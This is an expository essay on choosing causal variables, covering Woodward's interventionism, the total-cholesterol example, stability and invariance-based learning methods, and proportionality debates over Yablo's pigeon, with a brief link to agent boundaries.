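# Choosing and learning causal variables, and whether they reveal an agent's boundary

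## What is a causal variable, and why does the choice of variables matter?

A causal variable is a feature of the world that can take different values and appears as a cause or effect in a causal claim. Examples are the daily dose of a drug, measured in milligrams, and whether it rains tomorrow, which has two values, yes and no. Which causal claims a scientist can state, and which of them are true, depends on the variables she chooses. A poor choice can hide a causal relation or suggest one that does not exist. Philosophers of science have therefore proposed criteria for good causal variables, and machine learning researchers have built methods that construct coarse variables from fine-grained data. These criteria and methods bear on the question of where an agent such as an organism ends and its environment begins, because any answer sorts variables into those that belong to the agent and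 those that do not.

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, holds that only variables (strictly, whatever in the world corresponds to them) can stand in causal relations. The voltage across a cell membrane can therefore be a cause, but the membrane itself is a thing and so cannot literally be one. A cause must also be able to change. A variable "animal" could have the values lizard, kitten and raven, but nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard, so on Woodward's approach it is doubtful that being a raven causes anything.

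### Interventions and the minimal test

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation for a variable X, written X = F(Pa, U), gives its value from its direct causes, Pa, and a noise term, U, for everything the model leaves out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, reads each equation as a separate mechanism that one could disrupt without disturbing the others. An intervention that sets X to the value x, written do(X = x), disrupts one mechanism in this way by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

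Setting a variable can have different consequences from observing it. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, and P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm). But someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), because under the new equation the reading no longer depends on the pressure.

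Woodward defines an intervention by its causal features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that a process I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. If handing out a pill speeds recovery because patients expect to get better, the handing-out violates this condition.
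3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who gives the drug mainly to her fitter patients violates it.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The conditions do not refer to human beings, so a natural process with the right causal history satisfies them just as an experimenter does. Because they are stated in causal terms, they cannot reduce causation to something else. Woodward defends them on the grounds that one can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y.

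Under a minimal test for causation, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, some intervention on X changes Y or the probabilities of its values. A drug that helps only the few patients who carry a rare gene passes this test, as does one that helps nearly everybody. The test separates causes from mere correlates, but it does not rank causes. Ranking them requires further criteria, such as stability, the degree to which a relation continues to hold when the background changes.

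Methods for finding causes and boundaries also use two notions from probability theory, conditional independence and mutual information. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds for someone who already knows the third. For example, barometer readings and storms are correlated, but if air pressure is the only source of that correlation, a forecaster who has measured the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, usually measured in bits, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A fair coin toss and an accurate record of it have one bit of mutual information. Because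 the measure is symmetric, it cannot by itself distinguish cause from effect. It can also be positive when neither variable causes the other, as with the barometer and the storm.

### Causing and constituting

A person looks at a digital photograph and names what it shows. The brightness of a single pixel is a microvariable, a variable in the fine-grained description we start from. The mean brightness of the picture is a macrovariable, a variable whose value is a function of many microvariables. The pixels make up the mean brightness rather than cause it, because once they have their values, nothing further has to happen to determine the mean. The lamp in the room where the photographer stood caused the pixel values, and the picture may in turn cause the viewer's answer. If we want to know what causes that answer, the answer is the target of the inquiry.

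Variables describing a whole and its parts can be causally related as long as they are distinct. In Woodward's example, ion channels are parts of a nerve cell's membrane, yet the voltage across the whole membrane affects whether they open. Variables are not distinct in this sense when one is wholly or partly defined by another. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit correlate perfectly, but an intervention on the first with respect to the second would have to affect the second only through the first, and no causal path connects them because changing one is the same as changing the other. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, therefore treats the effect of X on Y as undefined when the two are logically related.

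Interventionists (philosophers who explain causation through interventions) therefore require that distinct variables can be set independently, meaning that each can be set to any of its values while separate interventions hold the others at any of theirs. The usual definition of a direct cause relies on this requirement. X directly causes Y if an intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. This definition makes no sense if some of those variables cannot stay fixed while X changes. A sum and its two parts together fail the requirement, because any two of them determine the third.

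The second condition creates a problem for models that contain both a macrovariable and its microvariables. Any intervention that changes the mean brightness also changes pixels, and the pixels have their own connection to the viewer's answer, so the condition, read literally, would disqualify every such intervention. Dong adopts Woodward's solution, which is that a route through the variables that make up X does not count as bypassing X. This works only if the model marks which links are causal and which are definitional. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) do this with two kinds of arrow in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*.

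### Total cholesterol

The standard example of a misleading macrovariable is total cholesterol, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). In the example, researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that the total is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of the diets produce conflicting results.

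Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose that

risk = 0.10 + 0.002 × LDL − 0.002 × HDL.

A total of 200 with LDL 150 and HDL 50 gives a risk of 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.30. A total of 200 with LDL 120 and HDL 80 gives 0.10 + 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.18. So do(total = 200) has no single effect on the risk. The direction of the effect is uncertain too. If a patient's LDL falls from 150 to 140 and her HDL rises from 50 to 80, her total rises from 200 to 220 but her risk falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Such interventions are ambiguous, meaning that the effect of setting the macrovariable depends on which microstate (here, which pair of LDL and HDL values) realises the chosen value.

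A coarse variable can still have an unambiguous effect. In the same invented model, the difference LDL − HDL replaces two numbers with one, just as the sum does, but every way of setting it to 100 gives a risk of 0.30. This is because the risk depends only on the difference, which the sum does not determine.

Spirtes and Scheines use a probabilistic model in which each kind of cholesterol is high or low, and a medium total means that exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. In their population, high HDL has probability 0.2 and high LDL, independently, has probability 0.4, so about 61 per cent of people observed to have a medium total have the disease. That figure reflects the mix of people who happen to have medium totals. Producing a medium total in someone would instead give a probability of 0.1 or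 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol was made high.

Spirtes and Scheines consider three ways to answer the question of what do(total = medium) does. One could report the whole range of effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or reply "can't tell". They reject giving a single number without a warning as misleading. Yet a randomised trial on total cholesterol would produce a single number, and nothing in the trial would reveal that the result depended on the particular diet or drug. Randomisation protects against confounding, where some third factor influences both treatment and outcome. But the problem here is the variable itself, so a larger trial with the same diet would have the same problem.

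A badly chosen variable can also make an algorithm infer the wrong direction of causation. Suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two kinds of cholesterol vary independently. The two diseases are then independent as well. Among people with the same total cholesterol, however, those with more HDL have less LDL, so the diseases are dependent given the total. When two independent variables become dependent given a third, it usually indicates that they are causes of the third. Casini and colleagues show that a standard search algorithm given only the total and the two diseases will therefore infer that the diseases cause total cholesterol.

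Applied carelessly, the minimal test misses all of this, because some ways of changing the total do change the risk. Woodward's fuller statement avoids this problem by counting an upper-level variable as a cause only if all or almost all of the ways of realising a given value have the same effect on the target, or give it the same probability distribution.

### When is an intervention well defined?

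Dong generalizes this lesson into a two-part condition. An intervention on X is well defined for studying X's effect on Y if, first, that effect is sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions that are at least conceivable, and second, the researchers can identify the effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they actually have. He offers this as a sketch and doubts that a rigorous definition is possible.

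The two parts matter because inconsistent results can come from either one. A dispute about obesity illustrates this. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, since reducing obesity by exercise and reducing it by diet would lead to different death rates. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention and does not depend on how anyone came to have that level of obesity. Dong partly agrees with Pearl, because exercise may lower mortality in ways that have nothing to do with body fat, which would make it a poor intervention on obesity without making the effect of obesity itself indeterminate. Whether that effect is determinate depends on the physiology of fat tissue, which Hernán and Taubman had not addressed.

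Pearl's reply does not work for total cholesterol. A minimal intervention that sets the total to 200 and leaves everything else alone still has to divide that amount between LDL and HDL, and the instruction does not specify how. If HDL is held fixed, then, as Dong points out for sums in general, intervening on the total amounts to intervening on LDL, which in effect replaces the variable. Dong finds a different defect in race. People disagree about what race is, for instance whether it includes ancestry or upbringing, so they would also disagree about which underlying variables an intervention on it changes.

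Whether an intervention is well defined also depends on which effect is being studied. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example in which the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. Setting the total to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease. It still has an ambiguous effect on the disease that HDL causes, whose probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is not. So it makes little sense to ask whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable without specifying the effect.

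Dong also does not want researchers to drop a variable at the first sign of ambiguity. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases. For example, two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity may serve well enough as a cause among habitats with similar interactions.

### Variable choice and boundaries

Woodward named the general issue "the problem of variable choice" in 2016. The same methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system when they are applied to different variables. He assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, though not that one set is best. If he is right, a causal analysis can go wrong before anyone has collected data. Reasons to prefer a variable include freedom from ambiguity, stability, and proportionality. Proportionality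 concerns how well a variable's level of detail matches what the target depends on.

A boundary divides a system's variables into those inside an agent, those outside it, and those through which the two interact. For a bacterium in a dish, the inside variables might be the concentrations of its internal proteins, and the outside variable might be the amount of sugar in the surrounding fluid. The states of its surface receptors and the rotation of its flagella would then be the variables through which the two interact. Drawing a boundary requires choosing which variables to list and then which group each belongs to. The list itself can be unsuitable. If its only sugar variable is the total in the dish, including sugar inside the cell, that variable belongs on neither side. It is also not obvious how to classify some variables, such as the amount of enzyme that the cell has released into the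 fluid.

Each way of sorting also produces its own macrovariables. "The state of the cell" is a function of the variables we place inside, and a claim that this state affects the surroundings must meet the same conditions as a claim about cholesterol. If the cell's state by definition includes the sugar just outside the membrane, it cannot be a cause of that sugar. If two protein arrangements count as the same state but lead the cell to take up different amounts of sugar, an intervention on the state has an ambiguous effect on the sugar outside.

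## Should we prefer variables whose causal relations are stable?

The minimal test for causation requires only one intervention that changes the effect in one set of circumstances. Many causal relations hold far more widely. Woodward holds that relations that continue to hold when other things change are more useful for explanation and control, which is a reason to prefer variables related in this way.

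### Invariance comes in degrees

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) calls a generalization invariant if it describes how one variable changes with another and would still hold under interventions. The correlation between barometer readings and storms is not invariant, because it disappears when someone sets the readings by hand.

*Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertilizer it receives. This equation is invariant to a modest degree. Suppose that an extra 100 millilitres of water a week adds a centimetre of height. If this holds when a gardener goes from 200 to 300 millilitres, the relation passes the minimal test for invariance. It is more invariant if it also holds from 300 to 400 and from 400 to 500, though at some point the roots will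 rot and the equation will fail. A separate question is whether the equation still holds in clay soil or in a cold summer. Soil and temperature are background conditions because they do not appear in the equation, and a relation is stable if it still holds when such conditions change.

In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) point out that Woodward uses "invariance" in different ways, and they reserve "stability" for invariance under changes in background circumstances. Following Woodward, they count a state of affairs as a background circumstance for the claim that X causes Y if the values of X and Y carry no explicit information about whether it obtains. What counts as background therefore depends on the choice of variables. For example, adding soil type to the plant equation changes it from a background circumstance to one of the causes.

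Woodward developed the idea of invariance in response to a problem about laws of nature. Many philosophers held that every explanation must cite a law and that laws have no exceptions. Few generalizations in biology or economics meet that standard, yet biologists and economists do seem to explain things. Hitchcock and Woodward propose that we stop sorting generalizations into laws and accidents. To explain anything, a generalization must pass a threshold of invariance, but those that pass can be more or less invariant. The plant equation passes but explains only a little, because it holds over a narrow range of conditions compared with a fundamental physical law. On this account, we can use a regularity about genes to explain a disease without first settling whether the regularity is a law.

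Causal relations don't all fall into a single order of stability. One relation is clearly more stable than another if it holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some where the other doesn't. If each holds in some circumstances where the other fails, then, as Blanchard and colleagues say, the comparison is difficult, and it may be impossible without a way to measure how many circumstances there are and how much each matters.

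### Sensitive causes

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, describes a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a glass bottle and shatters it. If she had thrown a moment later, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right, the rock would still have shattered the bottle. Suppose instead another child, Billy, had promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratched her nose. She scratches it, he keeps his promise, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, as it depended on her throw in the first case, but this dependence would vanish if Billy were absent or had made no promise. Woodward calls such causal relations sensitive.

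Two conditionals are involved here: if the cause occurs, so does the effect, and if the cause does not occur, neither does the effect. Woodward argues that our judgements depend mainly on how easily changes in the circumstances would make the first conditional false. This seems right for the rock. With a second thrower standing by, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had done nothing, but the mere possibility of such a thrower hardly makes anyone doubt that her rock broke it.

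Woodward presents this as an empirical claim about how people judge. Some will deny that the scratch caused the shattering, while others will call the claim true but misleading, and he does not try to decide between them. He observes that the case is less puzzling once we break the chain into two links, from the scratch to Billy's throw and from the throw to the shattering, because each link is less sensitive than the whole chain. So someone choosing variables to explain why bottles break would do better to use whether a rock hits the bottle than whether someone scratches their nose.

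### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that "stability" covers two different virtues. One causal generalization is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other holds, and in additional ones. It is more guiding if it states a condition that the other needs but leaves out.

Their example of breadth, originally from the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, is an imaginary gene that makes its carriers take risks. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping fails for carriers who cannot afford to jump or who live far from anywhere to do it. The claim that it causes risk-taking holds for them too, as long as some risky activity is available. Similarly, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, but only by causing thrombosis, which smoking and birth control pills can also cause. So the relation between thrombosis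 and embolism holds in circumstances where the relation between pregnancy and embolism does not.

Cholesterol is their example of guidance. They simplify the biology by treating HDL as harmless, whereas in Spirtes and Scheines's version it protects against heart disease. With this simplification, "high LDL causes heart disease" is no broader than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", because the two hold in exactly the same cases. The LDL claim is more stable because it specifies the kind of cholesterol, which the other claim leaves in the background.

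Breadth and guidance can therefore require opposite changes to our variables. We gain breadth in the gene example by making the effect variable coarser, from bungee-jumping to risk-taking, while we gain guidance in the cholesterol example by making the cause variable finer.

Breadth and guidance can also conflict over a single case. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with variant A of some gene. It cures some patients with variant B but makes others worse, for reasons too complex to state. "The treatment causes recovery" is the broader claim, since it covers the patients with variant B who recover. "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" gives more guidance. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid harm should rely on the narrower claim, but the broader one may be more useful if the aim is to cure as many people as possible. Blanchard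 and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the purpose of the inquiry, which means that a preference for stable relations need not pick out one set of variables.

They also warn that data on frequencies from a single population may not show that a causal link is fragile. If every carrier of the risk-taking gene happened to live next to a bungee-jumping site, the gene might raise the frequency of bungee-jumping as much as that of risk-taking, even though its link to bungee-jumping would still be fragile.

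### Does stability always favour fundamental physics?

Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, objects to the view that explanations are deeper the more invariant their generalizations are. He lists six ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another, such as being more accurate, holding under more interventions, and holding in more background conditions. The fundamental laws of physics are the most invariant in all six. On this view, then, no other science can ever give a deeper explanation than fundamental physics, however we weigh the six. Weslake thinks this conclusion is wrong, so he looks for a further dimension of depth.

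He also answers a possible objection to this conclusion, that an account of how the roughly 10²³ molecules of a gas in a cylinder move and collide leaves out something we can calculate with the ideal gas law, namely what the pressure would have been at a different temperature. If the gas is nothing over and above its molecules, any question about its temperature corresponds to a question about them, and the laws that govern the molecules determine the answer.

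Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, agrees that stability tends to favour finer variables, but she finds a way to make a coarser variable more stable. Suppose a pigeon pecks when it sees red or when someone tickles it or gives it food. Red produces pecking only if there is enough light and the nerves from the eye are intact. A coarser variable that groups red, tickling and food needs the right background conditions for all three, so its relation to pecking is less stable. However, we can include those conditions in the variable itself, so that it covers red in good light with intact nerves, food with enough moving air to carry the smell, and every other complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. Changes in the background then cannot upset the variable's relation to pecking, because the variable already includes the whole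 background. The relation is as stable as a law of physics, but it explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on a given occasion. Interventionists allow any variable that can take two values, so Franklin-Hall thinks they have no grounds for excluding this one.

In his reply, *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward applies criteria such as stability only to explanations that we can actually exhibit, meaning that someone can set them out in a form that shows how the effect depends on the cause. This excludes derivations that exist only in principle. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later explained it by working out what superconductivity depends on. Likewise, even if the behaviour of the stock market follows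 from fundamental physics, nobody has explained it that way.

In this reply, Woodward claims only that even if we could exhibit the explanations from physics, those from other sciences would be no worse in cases where the extra microscopic detail makes no difference to the effect. He does not claim that they would still be superior. He also accepts that human limitations help determine which explanations are candidates, but insists that how the candidates compare depends on more than our limitations. This seems right for stability, since whether a relation survives a change in temperature does not depend on anyone's skill at calculation.

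The restriction also helps with the pigeon, because no one could list every circumstance in which a pigeon would peck. It helps less with simple systems. For a lamp with a switch, a bulb and a fuse, anyone can define a variable that is "yes" when all the conditions for lighting are met. That variable's relation to the light is perfectly stable, so if it poorly explains why the lamp is on, instability can't be the reason.

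### Testing for invariance in data

Statisticians use the same idea to find causes, in a method called invariant causal prediction. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced it in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016). It needs data on a target Y and some candidate causes from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. The environments may differ because of interventions on the candidates, and the researcher need not know which ones. No intervention may act on Y itself, so the equation that gives Y from its direct causes is the same in every environment.

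For each set S of candidate variables, the linear version of the method tests the hypothesis that Y equals a weighted sum of the variables in S plus noise independent of them, with the same weights and noise distribution in every environment. The method accepts every set for which the test does not reject this hypothesis, then outputs the variables that belong to all the accepted sets.

The set of Y's true direct causes satisfies the hypothesis, so a test at the 5 per cent level accepts it with at least 95 per cent probability. When the test accepts that set, the intersection of the accepted sets contains nothing outside it. So, with at least 95 per cent probability, every variable in the output is a direct cause of Y. The output may still omit some direct causes, or even be empty.

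An invented example shows why the intersection matters. Let Y = 2X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. Then X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. X1 has variance 1 in environment A, and an intervention raises it to 4 in environment B.

| Variables used to predict Y | Environment A | Environment B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 5 | variance of Y is 17 | No |
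| X1 | slope 2 | slope 2 | Yes |
| X2 | slope 0.83 | slope 0.94 | No |
| X1 and X2 | slopes 1 and 0.5 | slopes 1 and 0.5 | Yes |

The slope of Y on X2 is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X2, which is 5/6 in A and 17/18 in B. The slope changes because X2 is an effect of Y, and how well an effect predicts its cause depends on how much the cause varies.

The last row is less obvious. Once we know X1, X2 adds only the difference X2 − 2X1, which is the sum of the two noise terms. These have equal variance, so our best guess is that half of the sum comes from Y's noise, however much X1 varies. A relation can thus be invariant across both environments even though one of its predictors is an effect of the target. With enough data, the method rejects the two sets that are not invariant, and the other two have only X1, the true cause, in common.

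If A and B had been identical, the method would have accepted the empty set as well and returned no variables. The guarantee does not hold if an intervention changes Y's equation, or if an unmeasured variable affects both Y and one of its causes.

### Learning the variables themselves

Invariant causal prediction selects from variables that someone has already defined, so it is little help with images, where the raw data are pixels and no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label "cow". Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), tries to learn suitable variables from the raw data. In their motivating example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

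The method learns a function Φ that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w that uses those features. It minimises total error over the training environments, subject to the condition that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in each environment separately. If the link between grass and cows is stronger in one set of photographs than in another, no single w can make the best use of grass in both, so the condition should exclude grass from Φ. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version fixes w and adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the error in some environment.

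The paper tested this on handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model using only a digit's shape could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. The digits were coloured so that colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent of test cases. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and reached about 17 per cent accuracy in the test, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation reached about 67 per cent.

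However, two environments are not always enough, as the worked example shows. Both 2X1 and X1 + 0.5 X2 satisfy the invariance condition in A and B. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 0.5, so invariant risk minimisation selects X1 + 0.5 X2, which uses the effect X2. If the noise in X2 has variance 9 in a new environment, the error of this predictor rises to 2.5, while the error of 2X1 stays at 1. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake because it keeps only the variables that all the invariant sets share, whereas invariant risk minimisation selects the most accurate invariant predictor.

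Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that the problem is general. They studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies. In the linear case, unless there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features, some solution satisfies the invariance condition, uses the environmental features, and has a lower training error than the best predictor that ignores them. Images have many incidental features, so ruling out such solutions could require data from very many environments. In the nonlinear case, they found predictors that nearly satisfy the condition in training but behave like ordinarily trained predictors on test data unlike the training data, which is where the method was meant to help.

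Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the candidate variables, and 30 candidates have more than a billion subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu et al., 2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve the problem in general, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Efficient methods need further assumptions about how the data arose.

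### Equally stable variables

Whether a stability test can detect a bad variable depends on how the environments differ. Total cholesterol looks like a stable cause of heart disease if every hospital prescribes the same diet, but its effect varies between hospitals that prescribe different diets. In the invented model of heart disease, each unit of total cholesterol raises the risk by 0.001 under a diet that leaves patients with three parts LDL to one part HDL, but by only 0.0004 under a diet that leaves them with three parts LDL to two parts HDL.

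Studying more environments cannot help us choose between variables that are equally stable. In this model, the difference LDL − HDL has the same relation to the risk whatever the diet, and so does the pair of separate values. Adding the patient's hair colour to the pair would not make the relation less stable. If the difference is still the better variable, it is better on grounds of proportionality, because it leaves out detail that the risk does not depend on.

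## How much detail should a cause variable carry?

Discussions of proportionality usually start with an example that the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was red, or because it was scarlet. "Red" seems the better answer, since "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she wouldn't have pecked at a crimson target.

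Some properties are more specific versions of others, as scarlet is of red and red is of coloured. Yablo's definition, as Woodward reports it, uses this relation and counts a property as proportional to an effect if it meets two conditions. First, the effect would not have occurred if a more general property had been present without this one. Second, the effect would still have occurred if this property had been present without any given more specific version of it. Red meets both conditions, because Sophie would have ignored a target that was coloured but not red, and would have pecked at a red one that was not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition, because she would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet.

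Philosophers disagree about whether the scarlet claim is false or merely worse than the red claim. According to the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that the red claim is true and the scarlet claim is false. Woodward thinks Yablo did not make proportionality a condition of truth, but that others do, such as Christian List and Peter Menzies. Woodward himself thinks the scarlet claim is true but leaves something out.

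### Red and scarlet as variables

Interventionists compare the two claims by spelling out the alternatives to "red" and "scarlet". The natural reading of the red claim uses a cause variable with the values red and not red, and an effect variable with the values peck and no peck. Setting the target to red produces a peck, and setting it to any other colour prevents one.

A scarlet variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet also passes the minimal test for causation, because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But "not scarlet" covers crimson as well as blue, so setting the target to "not scarlet" is an ambiguous intervention. Woodward considers a stricter test, on which X causes Y only if X has two values such that every intervention that changes X from one to the other changes Y in the same way. The scarlet variable fails this test. Woodward mostly uses the minimal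 test, partly because a claim can pass either one and still be uninformative.

In Woodward's view, a causal claim can go wrong by implying a dependence that doesn't exist or by leaving out one that does. On the minimal test, the scarlet claim implies only that some change away from scarlet would stop the pecking, which is true. It goes wrong by leaving out what happens with the other reds. Omission, unlike truth, comes in degrees, which is one of his reasons for treating proportionality as a matter of degree rather than as a condition of truth.

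### Condition P and two counterexamples

In 2010 Woodward proposed a condition, P, for measuring how proportional a causal claim is. The states of the effect should depend systematically on the states of the cause, and the dependence should come as close as possible to an ideal with two clauses:

- (a) The claim conveys accurate information about the conditions under which the different states of the effect occur.
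- (b) It conveys only such information, so that different states of the cause always go with different states of the effect.

Franklin-Hall sums this up as a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. The red variable has such a match, but a variable with a separate value for every shade does not, because changing the target from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to the pecking.

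Her counterexample is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the values match its responses one-to-one, and the variable meets P as well as the red variable does. But someone who relied on it would not know what the pigeon does when it sees crimson or green.

We can always construct a variable like this. One value is the exact circumstances before the effect, and the other is some equally exact circumstances that would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour and would have crashed at any speed above 30. A variable with the values 50 and 20 miles per hour meets P just as well as a variable for whether the car was going faster than 30. Franklin-Hall concludes that P can never be a reason to prefer a coarse variable to a fine one.

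In 2012, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober found a different problem with the idea that a proportional cause contains no more than its effect requires. They imagined a function that gives Y the value 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Y can be 6 without X being 3, so X = 3 contains more than the effect requires, but it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 on an occasion when X was 3. Woodward accepts that the example also counts against clause (b) of his own condition. Relations of this kind are common. Too little water and too much water might both leave a plant 20 centimetres tall, and this is not a defect in an equation that relates the plant's height to the water it gets.

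A variable that sorts causes by what they produce explains little about why Y took the value it did. Trying to save clause (b) by merging 3 and 22, along with any other values of X that give the same Y, would create such a variable, with exactly one value for each value of Y.

### Condition P*

Woodward's replacement, P*, applies to a comparison between causal claims. Suppose that several claims about the same target use different variables, and that all of them pass the minimal test. Other things being equal, P* tells us to prefer the claims that more fully represent how the target depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that doesn't exist. As with stability, Woodward compares only claims that someone can actually set out. The two conditions give different results for the pigeon:

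| Values of the cause variable | Condition P | Condition P* |
|---|---|---|
| Red; not red | Met | Captures the full dependence on colour |
| Scarlet; not scarlet | Not met, because other reds also produce pecking | Leaves out the other reds |
| Scarlet; cyan | Met | Leaves out every other colour |
| A separate value for each shade | Not met, because many shades have the same effect | Captures the full dependence on colour |

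P* handles Franklin-Hall's scarlet–cyan variable because P* compares variables with each other. Considered alone, the scarlet–cyan variable has no fault, since it fully captures how the pecking depends on its own two values. We see what it leaves out only when we compare it with the red variable.

P* also handles Shapiro and Sober's function, which captures the whole dependence by giving the value of Y for every value of X. Woodward notes that in a deterministic system, P* requires every value of the effect to come from at least one value of the cause, though this is not enough to satisfy P*. P* does not require a one-to-one match between the values.

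As the last row of the table shows, a list of all the shades, with a rule for which of them produce pecking, captures the dependence as fully as "red" does. Woodward allows that the list is less economical, but under P* this isn't a fault. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, observes that Woodward has thereby given up trying to show that coarse explanations are better than detailed ones. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example justifies giving this up. The example shows that a many-to-one relation can be causal and worth citing, but not that superfluous detail is never a fault. One could therefore accept P* and still count economy as a further, weaker reason to prefer "red".

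### Lumping causes together

Franklin-Hall expected defenders of proportionality to want to exclude the scarlet–cyan variable for covering too few possibilities. To do so, they need a requirement she calls exhaustivity. Under this requirement, the values of the cause variable must together cover all the circumstances that could bring about the effect or its absence, which makes the red variable better than the scarlet–cyan one. However, the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more circumstances than the red variable and still matches the effect one-to-one, so by the same reasoning it should be better still.

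Scientists do not explain things this way. If rabbits are scarce because foxes multiplied last year, an ecologist will cite the foxes. An exhaustive variable would group the foxes with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that bury young rabbits. Someone who hears that at least one of these happened learns very little about why rabbits are scarce.

Woodward replies that lumping causes together leaves out some of the dependence. An experimenter can set the target's colour and tickle the pigeon independently, so colour and tickling are distinct variables by the standard of independent settability. The two causal routes can also break separately. A blindfold prevents red targets from producing pecks, but tickling still works. A model with an arrow from each cause to pecking can represent the blindfold by removing the arrow from colour. The lumped variable has only one arrow, so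 it cannot represent this case. By P*, the separate variables are better. Shades of red, by contrast, are alternative values of a single variable, because a target that is scarlet all over cannot also be crimson all over. We can group them without losing any information about pecking.

Lumping also removes information that algorithms use to find causes. If colour and tickling vary independently and both cause pecking, they are dependent among the occasions when the pigeon pecks, just as HDL and LDL are among people with the same total cholesterol. This pattern can help an algorithm identify colour and tickling as separate causes, and it disappears if we replace them with one variable.

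Franklin-Hall had considered using separate variables and rejected it. She argued that if a network of variables can cover the possibilities together, it might as well contain the scarlet–cyan variable as the red one, and we lose our reason to prefer red. Woodward's requirement that variables be distinct largely answers this. To cover crimson and green, the network would need a second colour variable, and nobody could set the two independently, because a crimson target is neither scarlet nor cyan. The network could instead contain one variable with a value for every shade, but Woodward already accepts that such a variable does as well as red.

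She also argued that once we compare networks, the most detailed ones will always rank highest, because they let us answer the most questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Woodward again replies that only explanations we can set out are candidates.

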